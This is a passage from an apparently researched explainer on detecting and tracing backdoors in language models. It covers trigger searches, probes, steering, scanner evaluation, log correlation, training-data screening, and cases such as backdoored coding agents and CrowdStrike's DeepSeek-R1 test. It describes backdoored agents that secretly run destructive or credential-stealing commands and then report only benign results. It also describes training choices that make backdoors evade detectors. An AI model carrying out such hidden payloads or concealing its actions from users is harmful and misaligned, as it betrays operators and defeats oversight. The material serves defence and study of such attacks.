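On the topic models, the token search recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens for "Tell me seriously" and all 20 for the one-token trigger "mb". But the search took about 23 hours for one model with 600 million weights, compared with 20 minutes for the embedding version. It also considered only English text, which reduced the vocabulary from more than 150,000 tokens to about 58,000 but meant that it could not have found a trigger in another language.

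The penalty works less well when the trigger's own words suit the attacker's answer. CSO-LLM found the trigger "magnificent" but missed "fabulous magnificent" in every model that had it. But other positive words also set off the backdoor in those models, typically in 42% of cases, so a tester who varied the wording would have a good chance of noticing it.

CSO-LLM needs a small set of clean examples but no clean model. Its main limitation is that it works only on models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers. It could work on the insurer's model from the previous section if that model answered only "pay" or "refuse", but not if it wrote letters to customers. Li and colleagues leave free-text models to future research.

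### Probes and other uses of internal signals

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal signals, to detect when the model was about to misbehave. To build a probe, developers collect signals from two labelled groups of inputs and find a direction $v$ that separates the groups. For a new input with signals $h$, the score $v \cdot h$ shows which group it resembles more. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such probes as accurate at distinguishing normal from poisoned behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* models.

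A probe doesn't find the trigger, because it has nothing to detect until a prompt sets off the backdoor. Anthropic also suspected that the signal was strong at least partly because of how its researchers planted the backdoors. It left open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show a similar signal.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested whether the same kind of direction could switch a backdoor off. They were concerned about modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face, where individuals have uploaded more than 9,000 models with their refusals removed. Any of these uploaders could have added a backdoor at the same time. The researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's signals while it runs:

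$$
h' = h + c\,v
$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the push. The method was tested on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who already knew the trigger would need the method less.

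This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because detecting a behaviour and controlling it are different tasks. A signal can accompany the payload without causing it, just as Khilar's trace survived in a model that had lost its backdoor. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers from the model's internal signals. They assumed that the tester knew the payload and that the trigger had a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the signals that would produce the payload, then interpreted those changes to work out the trigger. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

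*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes a way to create a reference model when testers don't have a suitable one. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal signals on harmless prompts. The copy should match the suspect on other ordinary prompts but not on the hidden behaviour, which the harmless prompts never brought out. The method's developers report that some of this mismatch appears even on prompts that almost set off the backdoor, so it can guide a search for the trigger.

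In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron (a single unit of the network) in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They report that the differences help an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

### Why detection rates depend on the test models

Researchers have to build models with known backdoors to measure a scanner's detection rate. Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) that this rate depends heavily on how researchers train those models.

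On a standard benchmark of 140 models, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 96% of the clean ones. DBS detected 69% and passed 83%. A meta classifier, which is a program that learns to recognise poisoned models from statistics about their weights, also detected 69% but passed all the clean models.

The researchers then made their own backdoored versions of RoBERTa, an older text classifier, at three levels of training intensity. The moderate level used typical settings. Conservative training used less poison and smaller weight updates, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough. Aggressive training used larger updates and continued long after that point. The researchers compared each of these two levels with the moderate one across 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. Conservative and aggressive training each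 made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Yan and colleagues examined one trigger more closely to find out why. With conservative training, the search could still get close to the trigger, but the trigger's effect on the model was too weak to stand out. With aggressive training, the model responded so narrowly to the exact trigger that similar phrases gave the search almost no signal. Aggressive training also changed the weights far more than in the meta classifier's training examples, so the classifier no longer recognised the pattern.

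The type of task mattered too. PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in film-review classifiers, although it had done well on the benchmark's sentiment models. In Li and colleagues' tests, PICCOLO found 54 of 80 backdoors in film-review models and one of 40 in topic models, a difference that a single benchmark average can hide.

Yan and colleagues tested only one small classifier and older detectors, so their results don't show that Microsoft's or Khilar's methods have the same weakness. But neither method has been thoroughly tested for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the training data and trained each model until it stopped improving, and nearly all of the fixed-payload backdoors worked on at least 96% of prompts. Khilar also tried learning rates of a quarter and twice the usual value and recovered the trigger each time, but from only four models.

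A reported rate such as 36 of 41 therefore applies to backdoors like those in the test. An unknown backdoor in a downloaded model may have a weaker effect, a different kind of trigger or far less poison in the training data, so the rate doesn't give the probability that the scanner would find it. Before relying on such a rate, a tester should check how many different triggers and payloads the researchers tried, how large the models were and how much of the data was poisoned. If the tester has the base model of the suspect model, they can also plant a few harmless backdoors of different strengths in copies of it and see how many the scanner finds.

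## What can logs and their correlation reveal?

The operator of a deployed model can look for a backdoor in the requests the model has already answered. If a payload has appeared several times, the logs may show a phrase or condition shared by the requests that produced it. The operator can then replay those requests to test whether the phrase or condition is the trigger, and search the fine-tuning data for its source. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require guessing the trigger, but it works only if someone has already set off the backdoor.

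### What to record

Many applications store only the user's message and the final answer. Tracing a suspicious answer requires a fuller record, because the model also receives text that the user never sees and may take actions as well as write text.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full text the model received, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and the list of available tools | The trigger may be in any of these |
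| Version and file hashes of the model and adapter | The behaviour may have started with one version |
| Decoding settings, such as the amount of randomness and the random seed | A replay needs the same settings |
| The full output, including any reasoning before the answer | The final answer may not mention the payload |
| Token probabilities, where available | They show changes too small to alter the answer |
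| Tool calls and network destinations | The payload may be an action |
| The origin of each fine-tuning record | It connects a poisoned example to a supplier |

A file hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. OWASP recommends recording hashes of the approved weights after training and checking them before deployment and after every update. The tokenizer and configuration files need the same check, because changes to them can also alter the model's behaviour. A matching hash shows that the operator is running the approved model, but that model may itself contain a backdoor.

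OWASP also recommends hashing individual dataset entries, keeping old versions of system prompts and human-feedback data, and logging changes to training data, such as edits outside office hours. With these records, an investigator can find out who supplied an example and whether anyone changed it later.

Token probabilities take up the most space. A complete record of a 500-token answer from a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary would contain 25 million probabilities. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each step reduces this to 10,000, and the operator can calculate each step's entropy before discarding the rest.

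### Backdoored coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) can make coding agents run malicious commands. Three of those researchers also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment on the same threat that shows what an operator would need to record.

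A coding agent runs inside a harness, a program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights to issue a malicious command after a trigger appeared in a tool result. The trigger was a meaningless string in the name or contents of a file that the agent came across during an ordinary task. One malicious command deleted the project's files, another made the computer send every later command to the attacker, and the third let the attacker connect to the computer.

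The table shows attack success rates on five open-source projects that were not in the training data. The percentages in the headings are the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

| Payload | 4 billion weights, 25% | 4 billion weights, 50% | 9 billion weights, 25% | 9 billion weights, 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Send commands to the attacker | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
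| Open a connection | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

Each poisoned example came with a matching clean one, so poison made up about 17% or 25% of the final dataset. An outsider would struggle to contribute that much, but someone who publishes a finished model could do it easily. The false trigger rate was zero in 11 of the 12 cases and averaged 5% in the other.

Fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, which might have alerted a user. Syros and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on clean tasks to repair the damage. The smaller model's score on one coding benchmark fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning and rose to 35.6% after the repair. On a second benchmark, its score recovered to 40.9%, slightly below the original 42.9%. The attack success rate after the repair was 96.2%, but an operator who monitored only the agent's task performance would have had no reason for concern.

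The two payloads that left the project intact let the agent finish the user's task. In an example from *Kerkoporta*, the agent runs the malicious command alongside a normal search and then reports only the search results. The command would appear in the tool-call log but not in a log of requests and final answers.

The model's reasoning could also expose this backdoor, because the poisoned examples taught the model to acknowledge the trigger before acting. When Syros and colleagues left those acknowledgements out of the training data, the backdoor's success rate on the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. But they cite a study by Severi and colleagues in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless, so normal-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is clean.

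Another version of the backdoor required both the trigger string and a harness that offered a particular scheduling tool, though the agent didn't have to use the tool. With both present, the success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. With the string alone, it was zero for both. An operator who recorded the files but not the list of tools would see the same string cause an attack on one computer but not on another, and would be unable to explain why.

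Syros and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, screening its behaviour, and testing it in the harness it will use. They also recommend isolating agents and giving them only the permissions they need. They did not test a detector, so their results show what one would have to detect but not how often it would succeed.

### Which outputs to flag

An unexpected tool call is the clearest warning when an agent has a narrow job. A model that assesses insurance claims never needs to download a program, so a single attempt justifies an investigation. A coding agent downloads software regularly, so its operator needs a list of approved destinations to tell normal downloads from suspicious ones. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends restricting outbound traffic and requiring human approval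 for high-impact tool calls. These controls can stop the payload, and the operator can log each blocked attempt as a warning sign.

Near-identical answers to different requests may indicate a fixed payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looked for such answers to prepared questions. An operator can look for them in logs by grouping similar answers and checking whether the requests were also similar. Refusals and standard disclaimers will also form groups, so the operator has to exclude them first. The method would probably miss a varied payload such as insecure code.

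An operator can use token probabilities to look for collapsed entropy, which The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the signs of a trigger. Entropy is also low when a model copies a passage or answers a simple question, so the operator should compare entropy across requests for the same kind of task.

Other detectors check each input as it arrives. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of them. BadActs learns the normal range of a model's internal signals from clean inputs and flags inputs whose signals fall outside it. AttDef looks for words that contribute unusually strongly to an answer. MDP hides words and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. STRIP, described earlier, needs several extra runs for every request.

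A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false flags in a busy system. If 40 of 100,000 requests contained a trigger, a monitor with the rates given earlier for *Watch the Weights* would catch between 22 and 40 of them but could also flag about 1,000 normal requests. A single flag would therefore be weak evidence of a trigger, although the flagged requests might still have something in common.

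### Finding what the flagged requests share

Suppose an invented company has logged 100,000 requests and flagged 50 because the answer contained a web address that nobody had asked for. The average rate is 0.05%. A program can list every short phrase in the requests, along with recorded conditions such as the date, input length, available tools and model version. For each one, it calculates how much more often the requests were flagged than average:

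$$
\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{flagged requests with the phrase} \,/\, \text{all requests with the phrase}}{\text{all flagged requests} \,/\, \text{all requests}}
$$

The table gives the results for an invented project name and a common word.

| Phrase | Requests | Flagged | Share flagged | Ratio to average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Alder annex" | 40 | 30 | 75% | 1,500 |
| "please" | 20,000 | 12 | 0.06% | 1.2 |

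Chance could explain why "please" appears in 12 of the 50 flagged requests. With 20,000 uses of the word in the logs, about ten flagged requests would contain it anyway, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about 29% of the time. Someone who read only the flagged requests couldn't make this comparison and might think the word important. "Alder annex" appears in 30 flagged requests, far more than chance could explain, since the expected number is 0.02.

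A phrase that appears in very few requests can have a high ratio by chance. If a customer's surname appears in only one request and that request was flagged, its ratio is 2,000, which puts it above "Alder annex". A million phrases that each appear once would produce about 500 such cases by chance. The operator can avoid most of these by ignoring phrases that appear only once or twice. Counting different users also helps, because one person sending the same request 30 times is much weaker evidence than 30 people sending different ones.

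The other ten requests containing "Alder annex" were not flagged, perhaps because the backdoor works only some of the time or the monitor missed a few payloads. But if an email tool was available in all 30 flagged requests and in none of these ten, the trigger probably has two parts, the phrase and the tool, as in the coding agents that needed a particular tool. The program should test promising phrases under the conditions recorded in the logs.

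So far, the example has assumed a monitor without false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal requests would add

$$
99{,}950 \times 0.001 \approx 100
$$

false flags, making 150 in all. Two-thirds of the flags would now be false, and the average rate would rise to 0.15%. "Alder annex" would still have 30 flags in 40 requests, so its ratio would fall only to 500. The count for "please" would rise to about 32, with a ratio of about 1.07. Counting can therefore still find a strong pattern when most individual flags are wrong.

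A rarely used trigger is much harder to find. Suppose a phrase appears in four requests and one is flagged, giving a ratio of 167. If 10,000 harmless phrases also appear four times each, about 60 of them will have at least one flag by chance. False alarms may also be systematic. If the monitor mistakes a legitimate company address for a suspicious one, the phrase most strongly correlated with flags will lead the operator to a fault in the monitor rather than a trigger.

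Logs can't reveal a trigger that nobody has used. If a trigger appears in one request per million on average, 100,000 requests have about a 10% chance of containing it. An attacker can also choose when to use it, so a year of normal logs is weak evidence that no trigger is being held back for a particular target.

### Replaying a request without the suspect part

Correlation doesn't show which part of a request caused the payload. "Alder annex" might appear only in requests that use one department's template, and then every line of the template would have the same ratio as the phrase. The operator can separate the phrase's effect from the template's by replaying the requests with one part changed.

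The operator should first send the recorded text to the same model version, with the same settings, and confirm that the payload appears again. Next, the operator should remove "Alder annex" or, better, replace it with a harmless phrase of the same length, as in the paired tests described earlier. If the payload appears in nine of ten replays with "Alder annex" and in none of ten without it, chance alone would produce a difference that large in this direction only about once in 17,000 times. This result covers only one request, so the operator should repeat the comparison on several others.

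Replaying an agent's logged requests takes extra care because a file may no longer exist or a website may return a different page. The operator should give the model the recorded tool results and stop the replay before any new tool call runs. Replaying the same request on a reference model also helps to rule out prompt injection through a tool result.

If the operator has no candidate phrase, they can replace half of the request with harmless text and see whether the payload still appears. Repeating this on the half that triggers the payload narrows 30,000 tokens to one in about 15 rounds, plus repeat runs because the model's output is random. The search fails if the trigger has two distant parts, because neither half works alone. The operator can then replace smaller pieces one at a time while keeping the rest.

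A failed replay doesn't rule out a backdoor. The provider of a hosted model may have changed it since the original request, or the payload may have depended on something the log didn't record, such as the date in a hidden instruction.

### Tracing the behaviour to the training data

After confirming the phrase by replay, the operator can search the fine-tuning set for it. The search should include different spellings and synonyms, because the user's phrase may only resemble the one the poisoner planted. Suppose 60 of the 20,000 fine-tuning examples contain "Alder annex", and 55 of those add the same web address to the answer. If the origin records show that all 55 came from one contractor's upload, the operator has a plausible source.

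The best test is to remove those examples, retrain the model from the same starting point and replay the flagged requests. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few dozen overlooked variations could keep a backdoor working, so the operator needs to find nearly all of the poison.

A phrase search won't help if the trigger is a topic or a style. With access to the weights, an operator can instead estimate how much each training example contributed to the payload. One simple estimate uses the gradients introduced in the section on fine-tuning:

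$$
\text{influence of example } i \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot g_{\text{payload}}
$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for training example $i$, $g_{\text{payload}}$ is the gradient for the suspicious answer, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A positive result means a small training step on the example would make the suspicious answer more likely. On a small model, an operator can feasibly calculate this for 20,000 examples and then read the highest-scoring ones. The estimate is rough because the gradients change during training, and honest examples on the same subject may also score highly. The gradient filter that failed in Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues' tests had no known payload, so an investigation that starts from a bad answer may do better.

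The source may also lie outside the fine-tuning data, as with the pretraining backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. Searching the fine-tuning set would then find nothing, even if the operator knew the exact trigger.

Some backdoors involve no poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that creates a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration on an agent with 8 billion weights. The agent worked normally on a server problem for three turns. When a "connection refused" error then appeared, it issued a command to download and run an outside program. An analyst could easily mistake such a command for an attempt to fix the error. The trigger can also be a date, such as the start of 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft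 says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

For this attack, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Help Net Security explains that normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons tends to greatly change a few groups of weights. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could identify the edits, but only reliably when they had the original weights. In ITPro, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that finding experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who had designed edits to evade it.

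Even logs that trace an answer all the way back to a training record may not show whether anyone planted the behaviour on purpose. The contractor in the invented example might have copied a template that included a legitimate link for every "Alder annex" case, or used a public dataset without knowing that someone had poisoned it. Pairs of examples that differ only in the trigger and payload, and edits made shortly before training, are stronger evidence of intent. The operator may still need emails or access records to find out who made a change and why.

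### Screening the training set first

A company can also search its fine-tuning data before it trains the model. One way is to sort examples by loss, as described earlier. Another is SCOUT, a method by Afane and colleagues that looks for words with an unusually strong effect on the label.

SCOUT first trains a small temporary model on a balanced part of the suspect data, so that this model learns the same associations. It then removes each word from an example in turn and measures the change in the score for a chosen label:

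$$
S(w,x,c) = f(x)[c] - f(x \setminus w)[c]
$$

Here $x$ is the example, $w$ is the word, $c$ is the label, and $f(x)[c]$ is the score before the model converts it into a probability. The expression $x \setminus w$ means the example without the word. SCOUT averages this effect over all the examples that have the label and contain the word:

$$
\bar{S}(w,c) = \frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{x \in T_w} S(w,x,c)
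$$

$T_w$ is the set of those examples. SCOUT selects the words whose averages are above a chosen percentile and removes the examples with the suspect label that contain them. The company then discards the temporary model and trains the real one on the remaining data.

Scores may be more helpful than probabilities for longer triggers. In the earlier word-counting model with a five-token trigger, removing one token lowered the probability only from 98% to 92%, because the other four were nearly sufficient. The score fell from 4.0 to 2.4, which is easier to notice. A real network doesn't simply add up words, so the effect could be smaller.

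Afane and colleagues designed SCOUT to detect triggers that fit naturally into the text. In one of their attacks, the word "fever" pushed a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure. In another, the name of an invented social-media platform made a classifier describe people with a social-media addiction as psychologically healthy. A third made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider when a question mentioned eyesight. Filters that look for strange words are likely to miss these triggers. Afane and colleagues report that SCOUT detected these and older attacks without harming accuracy on clean inputs. The screening made fine-tuning take about 19% to 32% longer than normal.

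The experiments used small classifiers and chatbots with at most about a billion weights, and the older attacks poisoned 5% to 10% of the data. If much less of the data were poisoned, a trigger might appear too rarely for its average to stand out, or for SCOUT to consider it, since the method ignores words below a minimum frequency. The procedure also needs a target label, so a defender who doesn't know which label an attacker would choose has to repeat the search for each one, or 22 times for the medical dataset that Afane and colleagues used.

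The percentile threshold selects words even when the data are clean. With 10,000 eligible words and a threshold at the 99th percentile, SCOUT would select about 100, and some would be legitimate evidence for the label, such as "excellent" in a positive review. Removing every example that contains a selected word could discard a lot of useful data. A person can review the 100 words before deleting anything, and the company can test any that seem out of place as possible triggers in the finished model.

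## Have triggers been found in models that people use?

CrowdStrike, a US security-software company, has reported trigger-like behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a popular model, but could not establish the cause. Confirming an attack would require evidence that someone put the behaviour into a released model on purpose. In most other recent reports, researchers plant a backdoor in their own copy of a model to show what an attacker could do.

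None of the cases below is a confirmed attack on a model released for ordinary use, though there are too few to support a firm count. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes one that comes close. The trading firm Jane Street released three versions of DeepSeek-V3 with planted backdoors and challenged the public to find them. Anyone could download the models, but Jane Street had announced the backdoors. Contestants had the full weights and access to the models' internal signals, yet zxsimon lists automatically sending many varied prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

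Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, a method Microsoft's researchers developed for planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons. That statement covers only this one technique.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights, in January 2025. CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words make R1 write less secure code (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). It ran the downloadable weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the answers.

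The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was an assistant that generates code, and most versions added an organisation, a place or group, or both. One version said that the code was "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code. With 121 versions of the system prompt, there were 6,050 different prompts. CrowdStrike sent each one five times:

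$$
50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250
$$

Another language model rated the vulnerability of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 randomly chosen answers to check these ratings, and the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no additions. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Nearly three-quarters of those answers had no serious flaws, and CrowdStrike stresses that the words do not always produce insecure code. By comparison, many of the planted backdoors in earlier sections had success rates above 90% and false trigger rates near zero.

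CrowdStrike also says R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans). The company does not give a separate rate for each term.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the system prompt should have produced 250 answers, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline. A simple test that treats the answers as independent gives a 1% to 2% chance of a rise this large if the addition had no effect. But CrowdStrike tested 120 additions, so about two of them could show such a rise by chance. A word that raised the rate in many different settings would be much more convincing. CrowdStrike may have based its claim of significance on such a pattern, but its account does not describe the statistical test.

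### Phrases, contexts and missing comparisons

CrowdStrike's study is a phrase-and-context test on a released model, with political subjects as the candidate phrases and different organisations as the contexts. The published comparison is less controlled than the paired design described earlier, because the Tibet prompt differs from the baseline in setting, location and length. An industrial control system "based in the USA" would be a better comparison, but CrowdStrike does not publish a rate for that combination, although both phrases are on its list. The list also includes "run by the Islamic State", which could help show whether R1 reacts to subjects that are sensitive in China or to any alarming subject.

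Two examples come closest to showing the effect disappear in another context. In the first, R1 wrote secure code for a task involving PayPal payments. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into the program, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP (a programming language). Its response still described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

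In the second, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, using several of the suspected triggers at once. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Every site R1 built when they repeated the request had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Sites for a football fan club also had some flaws, but CrowdStrike says they were far less severe. It does not say how many times it repeated either request.

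The effect on refusals was clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In its hidden reasoning, R1 often planned the program in detail, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then gave only a one-sentence refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must have come from the weights. The refusals also make the security results harder to interpret. If R1 refuses some tasks more often than others, the programs it writes for Falun Gong come from a different mix of tasks than the baseline programs.

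### Did anyone intend it?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. CrowdStrike suggests that this training taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code.

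CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. The research it cites found roughly the reverse, that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave hostile answers on other subjects. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation. Running the same prompts on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the public model that DeepSeek built R1 from, would be a useful first test. If that model had the same weakness, pretraining would probably be the cause.

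VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulation, which implies an intent that CrowdStrike did not claim. Uren (2025), in a cybersecurity newsletter, discussed CrowdStrike's study under a heading about DeepSeek toeing the party line. That description fits the refusals better than the insecure code, since badly protected passwords do not promote any political position.

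Other explanations are possible. R1 could have learned the association in pretraining if code that appears near these names on the web comes disproportionately from small volunteer projects with weak security. A model that is close to refusing may also write shorter or less careful programs. Finally, a program for a Uyghur website may contain names that reveal its subject, and the judging model might rate such code more harshly. The check on 85 answers covered too few programs for each political term to rule this out.

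DeepSeek also made a smaller version of R1 by training an existing Llama model with 70 billion weights on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. The smaller model may have picked up this tendency from R1's answers, but testing the original Llama model the same way would show whether it already had it. One of the two Western models that CrowdStrike tested for comparison also has 70 billion weights, but CrowdStrike does not name it.

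R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can check the result. CrowdStrike published its list of additions but not its 50 tasks, so another team would have to write its own tasks. A replication would be especially valuable from a team that doesn't sell a security product.

### The demonstrations of 2026

Several demonstrations in 2026 involved tools and models that developers might use, but in each case the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves. In October, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* showed a model with 7 billion weights leaking a project's credentials through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, when a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor was in the downloaded model, and Codex only carried out the model's commands. Abliterated models have had their ability to refuse removed, and ProjectDiscovery considers this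 removal the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar attack with a model of only 600 million weights. The trigger was a request an office worker might make every morning, to summarise the day's meetings. It made the model try to collect credentials and a record of the session. The published example used a dummy credential, and Chaos Labs gives no success rate.

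In July, Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, made an open model write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took ten poisoned examples, and larger models were easier to compromise.

These companies have a commercial interest in the threat, since ProjectDiscovery sells AI security testing and Chaos Labs was promoting an upcoming product. Their results are still plausible, because Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft reached similar conclusions about coding agents. But a single successful run does not show how reliable an attack is, and none of these demonstrations shows how often real attackers attempt one.

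Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a more careful account in *BadEngram*. They work for Fujitsu and Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights released in August 2026. The model looks up some of what it has learned in a large internal table, and a small group of weights controls how the retrieved values affect its answers. Changing only those weights, 0.019% of the total, was enough to create a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests.

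The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to requests from two standard test sets. The researchers made a separate backdoored copy for each set.

| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

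The trigger is a meaningless string that hardly affects the original model, which serves as the reference. Subtracting the original model's small change on HarmBench leaves an effect of about 45 percentage points. A language model judged the answers, and a person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers from the backdoored copies disagreed with it on two. The backdoor in the AdvBench copy also worked on 45.0% of HarmBench requests, so it was not limited to the requests used to train it. On 100 harmless factual questions, that copy scored 84% and the original scored 87%, a difference small enough to be chance.

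A tester who compared only the main part of the model with the original would find no change. Fogel and colleagues therefore provide a program that also checks the memory weights against a list signed by the publisher. The program accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, but it can't detect a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed the list. The researchers say they aimed to show that such a backdoor can exist, not to estimate how common it is.

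### What a thin record can mean

Attackers may rarely plant backdoors because they have easier options. Malicious code in a model's files or an instruction hidden in a web page can also steal credentials, without the attacker having to train a model. Few people may be looking for backdoors, too. CrowdStrike needed 30,250 prompts to test one model for political triggers, which it says were fairly easy to anticipate. A trigger based on a company's internal project name would be much harder to guess. Even a serious search can miss a backdoor, and Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe "beyond any doubt".

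A rough calculation shows why the lack of confirmed cases doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that 1% of 9,000 models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face contained a backdoor, that researchers had thoroughly tested 1% of the models, and that their tests found half of the backdoors they encountered. The expected number of discoveries would be

$$
9{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.45
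$$

With these invented rates, researchers would have about a 64% chance of finding no backdoored models, even though 90 were available to download. If they tested every model equally well, they would expect to find 45, and finding none would be strong evidence that backdoors were rarer than 1%.

Testers may also find triggers without recording them as attacks, because outsiders cannot prove intent. CrowdStrike had R1's full weights and could read its reasoning, but it had neither the training data nor DeepSeek's internal records. A company that discovers its credentials were stolen knows that someone attacked it, but may never think to test its model.

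## How often do searches succeed, and can a clean result be trusted?

When a search finds no trigger, either the model has none or the search missed it. Researchers estimate how often searches miss by planting triggers in their own models and looking for them. In a July 2026 study of about 800 backdoored models, a scan of single tokens ranked the planted trigger first in only half of them, even though the researchers had put it on the list of candidates. Contestants in public competitions did worse.

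### A study of 800 poisoned models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in six open chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumed a tester who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model.

The triggers included the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a group of phrases referring to Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of Elon Musk triggered one payload, hostile remarks about him. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind.

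| Payload | 1 billion weights | 4 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labels harmful requests "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answers in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Criticises Musk | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The false trigger rate was at most 14%, except for harmful requests in the models with 8 and 12 billion weights, where it was 23% and 45%, respectively. Success did not rise or fall steadily with model size, and a few backdoors barely worked.

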